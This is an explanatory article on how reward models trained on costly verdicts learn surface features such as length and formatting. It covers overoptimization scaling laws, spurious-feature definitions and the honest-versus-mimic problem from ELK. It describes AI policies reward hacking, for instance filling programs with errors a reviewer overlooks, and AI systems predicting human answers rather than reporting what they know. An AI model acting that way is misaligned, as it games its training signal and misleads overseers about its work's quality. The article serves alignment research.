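# Reward models that learn the surface features of careful verdicts

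## How a costly verdict becomes a cheap reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how favourably a judge would regard the response. Developers use reward models to train large language models, mostly on work that no program can mark automatically, such as summaries, advice or legal analysis. The judge might be an expert, a paid rater or another language model that reasons at length. Careful judgments are slow and expensive, and training needs a great many of them, so developers use the reward model as a faster, cheaper imitation of the judge.

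Good responses tend to share surface features, such as a certain length, an assured tone or tidy formatting, so a reward model trained to imitate verdicts may predict approval from those features instead of from the qualities that earned it. A language model trained against that reward model then learns to produce the features. Researchers have tried to prevent this with more careful and informative judgments, but it remains disputed how far those judgments remove the problem and how far they only shift it elsewhere.

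The overseer is the person, model or procedure that produces the careful judgment. The verdict is that judgment, either a score or a choice between two responses. The policy is the language model in training.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that researchers first rewarded text generators for word overlap with a reference text, which produced text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback appeared in 2017, for games and robotics. A 2018 essay proposed separate reward models to capture human preferences. Researchers applied the method to summarization in 2020, and OpenAI applied it to general instruction-following with InstructGPT in 2022. In later work, AI systems supplied some of the verdicts.

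### Fitting the reward model

The policy writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and the overseer picks the better one. Repeated over many prompts, this yields a set of labelled pairs. Developers then take a pretrained language model, give it an output layer that returns a single number r, and adjust its weights until the numbers agree with the overseer's choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

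P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that the overseer prefers A is 73 per cent. If the overseer chose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the overseer chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is 2.7 times as large.

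The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to every response's score does not change any prediction, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The formula also leaves out the overseer's reasons, so using any property of the text that helps separate preferred responses from rejected ones will lower the loss, whether or not the overseer cared about it.

### Training the policy against it

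The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. A larger N means harder optimization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far selection moves the output from the policy's ordinary behaviour. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one. For best-of-N the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

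Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy's weights. In each round, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Developers often add a penalty for leaving the starting model, so that the policy maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from where it began. This problem has an exact solution:

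best policy(y | x) = starting policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the two responses scored 1.5 and 0.5 are the only candidates and start out equally probable. With β = 1, the optimum gives A, the higher-scoring response, a probability of 73 per cent. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, that rises to 98 per cent. Real training only approximates this solution, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied the formula directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt.

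Because of the exponential, small errors in a reward model can have large effects. Suppose the model adds half a point to every response with some irrelevant feature. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response with the feature, relative to an otherwise equal one without it, by e^5, or about 148.

### Why the overseer cannot score everything

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning in a run that made about 15,000 calls for a reward. A lawyer who needed ten minutes for each response would have spent 2,500 hours on that run. Best-of-N requires scoring even more responses. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, over a million responses in all. During training, no one can prepare the verdicts in advance, because every update changes the policy and the next batch of responses is new. Training cannot continue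 until that batch has been scored.

Expert review is the simplest kind of costly oversight, and price is not its only limit. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that paying people with more expertise for better labels works only as long as such people exist, and for hard enough tasks they don't.

One response is to give the reviewer critiques written by a model trained to point out flaws. Leike described an early OpenAI experiment in which people planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and the team trained a critic model to find them. The critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did, though the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs. In a harder test, people had to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. Those with critiques did better on average,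 but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". Even if critiques make reviewers more accurate, a person still has to read both the response and the critique, so assisted review is no quicker to scale than unaided review.

A strong language model can also act as overseer. Such an LLM judge may write pages of reasoning before it gives its verdict, whereas a reward model of the kind described above reads the response once and returns a number. Debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, needs several long texts for each verdict. Machines can produce all of this around the clock, but it takes many times the compute of a single reading, which is too much for every response in a training loop. The overseer therefore judges a sample, and the reward model learns from those verdicts to score the rest.

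### What "richer" oversight can mean

Proposals for better oversight often promise "richer" feedback, which can mean more than one kind of improvement. For example, a reviewer might compare two versions of a program by running tests on each.

The reviewer might run more tests and so pick the wrong version less often. The label is still just a choice of A or B, but it is more accurate. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues varied only accuracy. They compared labels that always favoured the truly better response with labels drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6 per cent of the second set differed from the first.

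The reviewer might instead record more detail, such as which test failed and why, separate marks for speed and clarity, or a result for each item on a rubric (a list of written criteria). The label then carries more information than a single choice, even if the choice itself is no more reliable.

Or developers might give the reward model the test results along with the program every time it assigns a score, so that it has more of the information the overseer saw.

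It is easy to make one of these improvements and expect the benefits of another. Labeling a program with a note that a certain test failed teaches the reward model to predict such notes from a program's text, but does not supply the test result for the next program. If two programs look equally good as text and differ only when run, a reward model given only the text has to guess, however careful the reviewer was. Full access to the evidence does not correct an overseer who misreads it, because the reward model will learn the misreading.

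### Reward up, quality down

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises while the quality that developers meant the reward to track stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation and their numbers are out of date, but later studies still build on the design of their experiments.

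Human verdicts on every response would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which was not used to train the policy. The proxy score kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

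With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value by d = a/b. The authors chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves turned down later. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping the training early would have, though the authors thought this result might depend on their settings. They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh verdicts during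 reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold reward should rise by b × d × log k, assuming a and b stay constant. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same improvement.

Random error alone does not explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normally distributed, then responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) of a point, which is less than one but never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens.

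The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment measured only the reward model's failure to predict the overseer. It could not detect an overseer who approves of the wrong things, which the paper lists as the experiment's main limitation.

The curve has since turned up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without any separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter overseer, and asked how the highest attainable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. It grew roughly as the square root of log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts that quantity only from about 2.5 to 3.6. (For their smallest proxies, plain log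 M fitted almost equally well.) Their theory bounds the gain in true reward by

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let K grow only as fast as log(pM), because a looser limit invites the policy to exploit the proxy's mistakes. An overseer who can afford few verdicts thus supports only a little optimization. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the advice still needs a test in full training.

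Actual training can go wrong early. In the 476-step legal-reasoning run of *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. At the end of the run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

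Enough training against a flawed score does not always lower real quality, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that it eventually will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of best-of-N selection against it will do systematic harm. Quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour something that the policy can easily produce more of.

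## What separates a surface feature from the substance of a verdict

The substance of a response is the set of properties that would lead a sound overseer to approve it, such as a correct result or a complete argument. A surface feature is a property that can change while the substance stays the same. A policy can easily learn to write longer or more confident answers, and whether a reward model is wrong to score them higher depends on why the overseer approved of such answers.

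Two edits to a correct answer can test whether a reward model responds to substance or to surface features. The first edit doubles the length of, say, an answer to a history question without adding any information. The substance has not improved, so a reward model that raises the score is responding to length. The second edit keeps the original length and phrasing but changes one date, so that the answer is wrong. A reward model whose score does not change is missing the substance. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. For example, a model that gives every response the same score passes the first test but fails the second.

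### Conditional averages and counterfactual pairs

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a statistical definition. They start from a list of measurable features of a response y to a prompt x, written φ₁ to φ_K, and a true reward R(x, y), the quality that developers actually want. A feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R(x, y) | x, all the listed features] does not depend on φᵢ

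The average is taken over a fixed set of test responses, the audit distribution. A feature is spurious if, once you know the prompt and the other features on the list, it adds no information about the expected true reward. Lamparth and colleagues call every other feature structurally relevant.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the long answers in a test set are correct but only 40 per cent of the short ones are, and that the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Long answers then earn 0.8 on average and short ones 0.4, so length predicts the reward. But a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 at any length, so length is spurious if developers thought to measure correctness. If they didn't, the same definition makes length structurally relevant, because nothing else they measured accounts for the difference.

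It also requires responses that differ in one feature and match in all the others. If the other features fully determined φᵢ, conditioning on φᵢ would add nothing, and φᵢ would automatically count as spurious. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, a writer can lengthen an answer without adding exclamation marks, but a very short answer has no room for many. Bullet points and headers are tied to length in the same way, but an overall rating of a response's confidence is not.

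Causal definitions compare two versions of one response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write T(z) for the prompt and response as they would have been if a spurious factor Z, such as length, had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

This is close to the first half of the everyday test, but someone has to decide beforehand that Z is spurious, and the pairs are hard to make. Wang and colleagues point out that, given a response of length 100, it is very hard to construct the response of length 50 that would have existed instead. Shortening a real response is also likely to remove some of its content. Pairs are easy to make only when the feature can be deleted without changing the rest of the answer. One example is the sentence "Yes, you are right.", which the researchers put in front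 of the preferred answer in 80 per cent of pairs in one dataset and in front of the rejected answer in the rest.

Because they lack pairs, Wang and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the reward model's output should be statistically independent of Z. In the example of the long and short answers, this would rule out a perfect reward model. Correct answers are more common among the long ones, so a model that scored only correctness would still score long answers higher on average. (They also test a version that requires independence separately among preferred and among rejected responses, which eases the problem.) *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the non-spurious variables behind a text as those independent of the spurious attribute. By that definition, correctness would be spurious in the example just because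 it is more common in long answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also give a causal version of their definition, in which a feature is spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features on the list. The causal and statistical versions agree when responses vary enough and no hidden common cause links the features to the reward. Preference data alone cannot show whether these conditions hold.

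### Features that carry some evidence

Length is a surface feature of a proof, even though filling a gap usually makes the proof longer. The overseer approves of the new step, so the approval should remain if the author trims other sentences until the proof is back to its old length. The overseer should not approve if the author instead adds the same number of words in idle commentary.

Numbered lists are harder to classify because they can be substance for one prompt and surface for another, which is one reason to judge features relative to the prompt. In instructions for changing a tyre, the order of the steps is part of the substance, because the driver should loosen the wheel nuts before jacking up the car. A paragraph with "then" between the steps would preserve that order, but a reader at the roadside easily loses their place in a paragraph, so an overseer who cares whether people can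 follow the instructions has a good reason to prefer the list. Numbering three loosely related opinions doesn't help the reader in this way.

Confidence can help or harm an answer depending on whether the answer is right. Suppose a sound overseer scores a correct answer 1.0 if it is confident and 0.8 if hedged, and a wrong answer 0 if it is confident and 0.3 if hedged. Confidence is structurally relevant by the statistical definition, because it changes the reward even when correctness is known. But a reward model that adds points for confidence will overrate confident wrong answers. The overseer values the match between confidence and correctness, which a reward model can't measure from tone alone.

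Many features are partially informative about quality. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case. A longer answer may be more comprehensive, but length also varies with hedging, flattery of the user and the padding that models produce under uncertainty.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that 70 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones are long. A long answer then has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, so a reward model with no better evidence ought to favour long answers. But length is only evidence of correctness when answers are written in the usual way. Once a policy makes every answer long, only half of the long answers are correct, and the reward model still gives them extra points for length.

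Lamparth and colleagues explain that statistics on preference data generally cannot separate a useful part of length from a useless part that could be removed, because the part that tracks the true reward need not be the part that contributes to it. Their definition therefore tends to class length as structurally relevant, and their method can miss cases where optimization shifts toward length. They regard the division between spurious and relevant features as a rough summary of a continuum.

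### Three things a reward model could learn

A reviewer might judge programs carefully but always overlook errors that occur when two users write to the same file at once. Programmers who write many comments might also tend to write working code. A reward model trained on this reviewer's verdicts could learn to recognize programs that work, which is the substance of the verdicts. It could instead learn to simulate the reviewer, including the tendency to miss those errors, or it could just count comments, which are a surface feature.

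On most of the training pairs, the shortcut, the simulation of the reviewer and the substance would all favour the same program. A sound program without comments would reveal a reward model that relies on the shortcut. A program with the two-user error would distinguish a model that judges the substance from one that simulates the reviewer, but only if the tester knows about the error. Testing the reward model on fresh verdicts from the same reviewer would make the simulation look perfect.

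In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined training an AI on questions that people can answer reliably. The hope was that it would learn to report honestly what it knows, which he called the intended policy. The AI might instead learn to predict what a person would answer. The two policies give the same answers throughout training but differ on questions that people could not have answered by themselves. Christiano used "instrumental policy" more generally for any policy that answers well only because doing so lowers the training loss.

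He gave two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. An AI that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions. And if the training answers contain predictable errors, a policy that reproduces the errors has a lower loss than an honest one.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows the size of the second effect for a reward model. Suppose the overseer picks the worse response in 10 per cent of pairs, always for the same recognizable reason. A reward model that tracks only which response is better achieves its lowest average loss, about 0.33, by giving the better response a 90 per cent chance of being picked each time. A model that also predicts the errors can bring its loss close to zero. If more careful review cuts the errors to 1 per cent, predicting them still lowers the loss by about 0.06.

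Evan Hubinger worked on the problem with Christiano and set it out more formally in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He compared two AI systems that share a model of the world and draw the same conclusions from it. The honest one translates a question into its internal terms, finds the answer and translates it back. The mimic treats the question as a string of characters and looks up its conclusion about what a person would say in response. Both can fit every training example. This work led to a research programme called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this kind of training gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth over whatever the questioner believes.

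In the comments under Hubinger's post, one participant suggested using a debate to settle which of two answers is better, with the honest system supplying its beliefs on simple closed questions. Another replied that this mostly moves the problem, since the choice between answering honestly and predicting human answers becomes one between "judging honestly vs predicting human judgments". Whether Alice's or Bob's answer is better is a question with only two possible replies, but answering it correctly for every possible pair still requires a full model of human values. The second commenter expected a learned judge to end up predicting human judgments.

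That objection applies directly to reward models, which developers train to predict judgments. It is weaker when a debate narrows the dispute to a point that the human judge gets right, because the honest judgment and the predicted one are then the same.

The thread also raised a problem with the idea of a sound overseer. Nobody would trust Alice's answers if someone were blackmailing her, but it is less clear whether to trust them if she is mildly anxious, unusually optimistic or slightly distracted. A simulation of Alice returns whatever she would say in that state. Anyone who wants the substance of her verdict instead has to decide which states to correct for, and can't do that from the verdicts alone.

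### Essay grades and page layouts

Long before researchers trained language models, they were using surface features to predict judgments that take people time and effort to make. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he used "trin" for a quality that matters in itself to a human judge, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer could count that approximated a trin or correlated with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Page distinguished simulating a teacher's judgment from analysing an essay, and his first programs attempted only the simulation.

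At least four teachers graded each of 272 school essays, and the program measured 30 surface features, which Page called proxes. The teachers' grades had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of words in an essay, 0.34 with the number of commas, 0.51 with average word length and −0.23 with the number of apostrophes. All 30 proxes together had a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the grades. Page then fitted the weights on half of the essays and used them to grade the other half. He printed the correlations among four teachers and the computer, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and used the title to invite readers to guess which judge was the computer.

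The program therefore used shortcuts to imitate the verdicts well. *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis* (Miller, 2003) reviews the objections to it. Students could pad their essays to raise their scores, because the program rewarded length. Education Week (1995) reported that raters also tended to score longer essays higher. Later versions usually took a root of the length, so that each extra word added less, and Page proposed flagging unusual essays for a person to read. Miller also describes a student who writes about the human heart and consistently confuses the left ventricle with the right. A teacher might take off many marks, but Page's program and the two rival methods that Miller discusses would not detect the error. This example is the second half of the two-way test, in which the substance changes while the countable features stay the same.

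*Paper Gestalt*, a 2010 satire published under the pseudonym von Bearnensquash, proposed to relieve the reviewers of computer-vision conferences by judging papers on their looks. Its classifier used only shrunken images of the pages. At a setting that rejected 15 per cent of the good papers, it also rejected more than half of the bad ones. The satire included Maxwell's equations, which had nothing to do with its argument, because equations improve a paper's appearance. The classifier then gave the satire itself an 88.4 per cent chance of being good.

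In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) repeated the experiment with a neural network trained on papers from 2013 to 2017 and tested on papers from 2018. The network classified 92 per cent correctly, but calling every paper good would have scored 80 per cent, because 978 of the 1,225 papers in the 2018 set were good. Still, the network could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4 per cent of the good ones. Heat maps showed it responding to a partly empty last page and to a first page without an illustration. Both are plausibly informative, since authors who polish the layout may well have taken care over the research. The network rejected Huang's own paper with 97.4 per cent confidence, which Huang attributed mainly to its incomplete pages.

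The page headers were a purer shortcut, because a header is no evidence of a paper's quality. They differed between good and bad papers because of where the files came from. When Huang left them in, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and the test papers. The perfect test score came from a correlation that existed only in the collected data, since a new submission would not carry a header.

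Neither study had access to rejected submissions. Both used papers from the conferences' workshops as the bad examples, and some of Huang's workshop papers had also been accepted at the main conference. The classifiers therefore show that layout predicts where a paper appeared, but how well it predicts reviewers' verdicts on actual submissions is still an open question.

### Label noise and reward hacking

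Random label noise is an error in the verdict that doesn't depend on any feature of the response, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. If the overseer who gets 10 per cent of pairs wrong does so at random, no reward model can predict the errors, and simulating the overseer has no advantage over tracking the substance.

Page corrected for this kind of noise in a second study, in which eight teachers rated each essay on five traits. The teachers agreed less about creativity than about mechanics, and the reliability of their pooled ratings was 0.72 for creativity and 0.85 for mechanics. The program's correlation with the creativity ratings was 0.66. Dividing by the square root of 0.72 gives 0.78, an estimate of what the correlation would be if the ratings were perfectly reliable. The same correction raises the correlation for mechanics only from 0.64 to 0.69. Page concluded that the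 program's apparent trouble with creativity was due to the unreliability of the teachers' ratings.

The correction assumes that judges' errors are independent. If all eight teachers overvalued long words, the formula would count their agreement as good judgment. Collecting more verdicts averages out random noise but not a shared preference. Ng and colleagues, who model each labeller's noise as a separate term, also find that a spurious factor used by every labeller cannot be distinguished from a real one without outside information.

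Disagreement between raters can reflect consistent differences in judgment rather than noise. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to interviews, the psychiatrists differed consistently because they used incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds.

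Reward hacking, by contrast, happens only under optimization. A reward model that sorts an archive of old answers by length relies on a surface feature, but no policy is adapting to it, and the ranking may be fairly good if length correlated with quality when people wrote those answers. Page's program was in a similar position until students learned how it worked and could write to suit it.

A policy can also hack a reward model that is not biased by length, tone or formatting. If the reward model perfectly simulates a reviewer who overlooks two-user errors, the policy can fill its programs with these errors without losing reward.

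## Why a reward model may learn the surface

A reward model can come to rely on surface features even when every verdict in its training data is correct. The argument for this has four premises:

1. In the training pairs, surface features correlate with favourable verdicts.
2. A verdict does not include the overseer's reasons, so many different reward functions fit the same verdicts.
3. The reward model can read the surface more easily than the substance. The overseer had time, tools or an opponent's critique, and the reward model has only the response.
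4. Optimization then produces responses in which surface and substance come apart.

Any of these can be false for a particular task, and a developer who can make one of them false can prevent the problem.

### Correlations in the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work showing that the longer response was preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open preference datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists an agreeable tone and flattery as other features that correlate with preference labels.

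Even an imbalance of this size can influence a reward model, because any improvement in prediction lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the time, a model that uses only length can reduce its average loss from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.673. The same earlier work found that reward models turned the mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

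A better objection is that the correlation is an accident of the data, and developers can remove it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe a project that selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million and trained reward models that were unusually robust to length and formatting. But this kind of selection works only on features that someone has thought to measure, and the balance has to hold within each kind of prompt. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of coding and chat pairs, and the longer response wins 70 per cent of the coding pairs and 30 per cent of the chat pairs. Length is balanced over the whole dataset, but a reward model that can distinguish code from chat can still use length to predict which response wins.

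### What a verdict leaves open

Suppose an overseer compares two explanations of a tax rule and prefers the one that is both longer and more accurate. The verdict would be the same whether length or accuracy decided it. A large set of verdicts is much less ambiguous, because every pair in which the shorter explanation wins is evidence against judging by length alone. Ng and colleagues proved two theorems about when the data are enough to determine the substance. One applies when developers already know the spurious attribute, such as length, and can observe it. If that attribute varies enough, the data determine all the variables that are independent of it, up to a reversible re-encoding.

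The other theorem is for developers who don't know which attributes are spurious but have several labellers, each of whom uses some of the variables behind a response. If one labeller uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, they share only 3 and 4, which count as the substance under the theorem. This works only if every labeller uses all of the substance, no spurious variable influences every labeller, and the labellers weight the variables differently enough.

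Careful oversight tends to break these conditions. When verdicts are expensive, developers may have a single overseer, or many copies of one LLM judge with the same preferences. Both theorems also assume that the text of a response determines the variables behind the verdict. This assumption may not hold when the overseer relied on test results.

### Reading the surface and reading the substance

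Anyone can count the words in a proof, but finding the gap in it may take an expert an hour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for how hard it is to predict expert verdicts from text alone. Ten AI safety researchers judged proposals for safety research that a language model had written. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence after the discussion.

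AI models then predicted which proposal that researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the choices at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at its lowest. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would match 77 per cent, based on scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

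The extra care made the verdicts more consistent. Agreement with other researchers was 53 per cent for all initial preferences and 68 per cent for strongly confident ones after discussion. But some of what mattered in the discussions was not in the proposals, and a reward model trained on the final verdicts would have only the proposals as input. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 per cent of disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and 9 per cent to one researcher not knowing about earlier work.

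This gap does not itself show that the models relied on surface features such as length or tone, because a model could score 60 per cent if it simply knows less about the field than a researcher does. Baig and colleagues did find that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. But these were general-purpose LLM judges, not trained on the researchers' verdicts.

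The human verdicts may not have been very careful either. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The reader thought neither had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The RM-Bench test gives more direct evidence that reward models rely on surface features. A language model produces versions of each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on Skywork, a public preference dataset, and tested it on RM-Bench. When both responses had the same style, the reward model picked the correct one 70.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.6 per cent when the correct response had the more elaborate style and fell to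 42.4 per cent when the wrong response did. The reward model could evidently detect correctness to some extent, but a more elaborate style was usually enough to make it choose the wrong answer.

Reward models may not need the whole response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of all the responses in three preference datasets and trained small reward models, with about 2 billion parameters, on what remained. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark, the model trained on full responses from the Skywork dataset scored 75.9 per cent. Training on only the first 40 per cent of each response gave 76.4, and training on the first quarter gave 69.9. Keeping the first half raised the score from 66.0 to 72.2 on another dataset and lowered it from 73.9 to 73.3 on the third.

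These models may have judged responses by more than the manner of their opening, because the opening often contains the answer. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response answers it in the first sentence. Cutting both responses by the same proportion also leaves the longer one longer, so a model could still use length. The totals were similar even though scores in some categories changed a lot. On Skywork, keeping 40 per cent of each response raised the score for reasoning from 70.4 to 81.0 but lowered the score for ordinary chat from 80.7 to 70.4.

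The experiment shows that the second half of the responses did little to improve these small models' scores on this benchmark. A larger model might have learned more from the endings. A better test of whether a reward model's score depends on the end of a response would use pairs of responses that start the same way and differ only later.

The example of 9.11 and 9.9 also shows where the third premise fails, since a reward model that can do the arithmetic can identify the right answer without tools or an opponent's critique. The premise is most plausible for long programs, research proposals and other work whose quality is hard to judge just by reading.

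### When length and correctness conflict

A small calculation shows how the first three premises combine. Suppose one answer in each pair is correct, and the overseer always picks it. The correct answer is the longer one in 70 per cent of pairs. The reward model can also estimate from the text which answer is correct, and this estimate is right in 65 per cent of pairs, whether the correct answer is longer or shorter.

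The two cues conflict when the estimate favours the shorter answer, which can happen in two ways:

longer answer correct, estimate wrong: 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245

shorter answer correct, estimate right: 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195

The cues therefore conflict in 44 per cent of pairs, and the longer answer is right in about 56 per cent of those (0.245/0.440). The most accurate predictor picks the longer answer in these pairs as well as in those where the cues agree, so it always picks the longer answer. It is right in 70 per cent of all pairs, while a model that relied on its estimate of correctness would be right in only 65 per cent. A developer who compared the two on new verdicts from the same source would choose the one that measures length, even though every verdict was correct.

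Random errors by the overseer don't change this choice. If the overseer picks the wrong answer in a random 10 per cent of pairs, the longer answer wins 54.5 per cent of the conflicts instead of 56. More noise would bring the figure closer to 50 per cent but could not push it below. A perfect overseer would therefore give the reward model slightly more reason to favour length.

With a better estimate of correctness, the most accurate predictor follows substance instead of length. If the estimate is right in 85 per cent of pairs, it conflicts with length and is wrong with probability 0.105, and it conflicts with length and is right with probability 0.255. The longer answer is then right in about 29 per cent of conflicts (0.105/0.360). Giving the reward model the overseer's test results could improve its estimate, and training it on the overseer's reasoning might too.

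Developers can also break the correlation by collecting pairs in which the longer answer is correct only half the time. The longer answer is then right in 35 per cent of conflicts, so even the 65 per cent estimate is a better guide than length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet got a similar effect by giving some of their existing training pairs more weight than others. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent where style favoured the wrong answer, and fell by only 1.5 percentage points where the styles matched.

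More accurate verdicts do help when the bias towards length comes from the overseer. Suppose the longer answer is correct in only half of all pairs, but the overseer wrongly picks it in 40 per cent of the pairs where the shorter one is correct. The longer answer again wins 70 per cent of the verdicts. When the reward model's estimate favours the shorter answer, which is then correct with probability 0.65, the overseer picks the longer one with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61, so the best predictor of the verdicts follows length. Correcting the overseer's mistakes lowers that probability to 0.35, and the best predictor then follows substance. The longer answer wins 70 per cent of the verdicts in both examples, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone whether better verdicts will help.

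### How weight ends up on a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out the mechanism for many features at once in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple policies in their theory, the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model that adds up weighted features, so the result also applies to such a model.

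They divide the features into core features, which determine the true quality of a response, and spurious ones. Write Δc and Δs for the differences in a core feature and a spurious feature between the preferred and the rejected response. With one feature of each kind, and as long as the predicted score differences are small, training gives the spurious feature a weight proportional to

(E[Δc²] × E[Δs] − E[ΔcΔs] × E[Δc]) / (E[Δc²] × E[Δs²] − E[ΔcΔs]²)

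The first term in the numerator comes from what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, where preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average, as when they tend to be longer. The second term comes from core–spurious correlation, where the two differences vary together. This correlation can put positive or negative weight on the spurious feature even when the feature is equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

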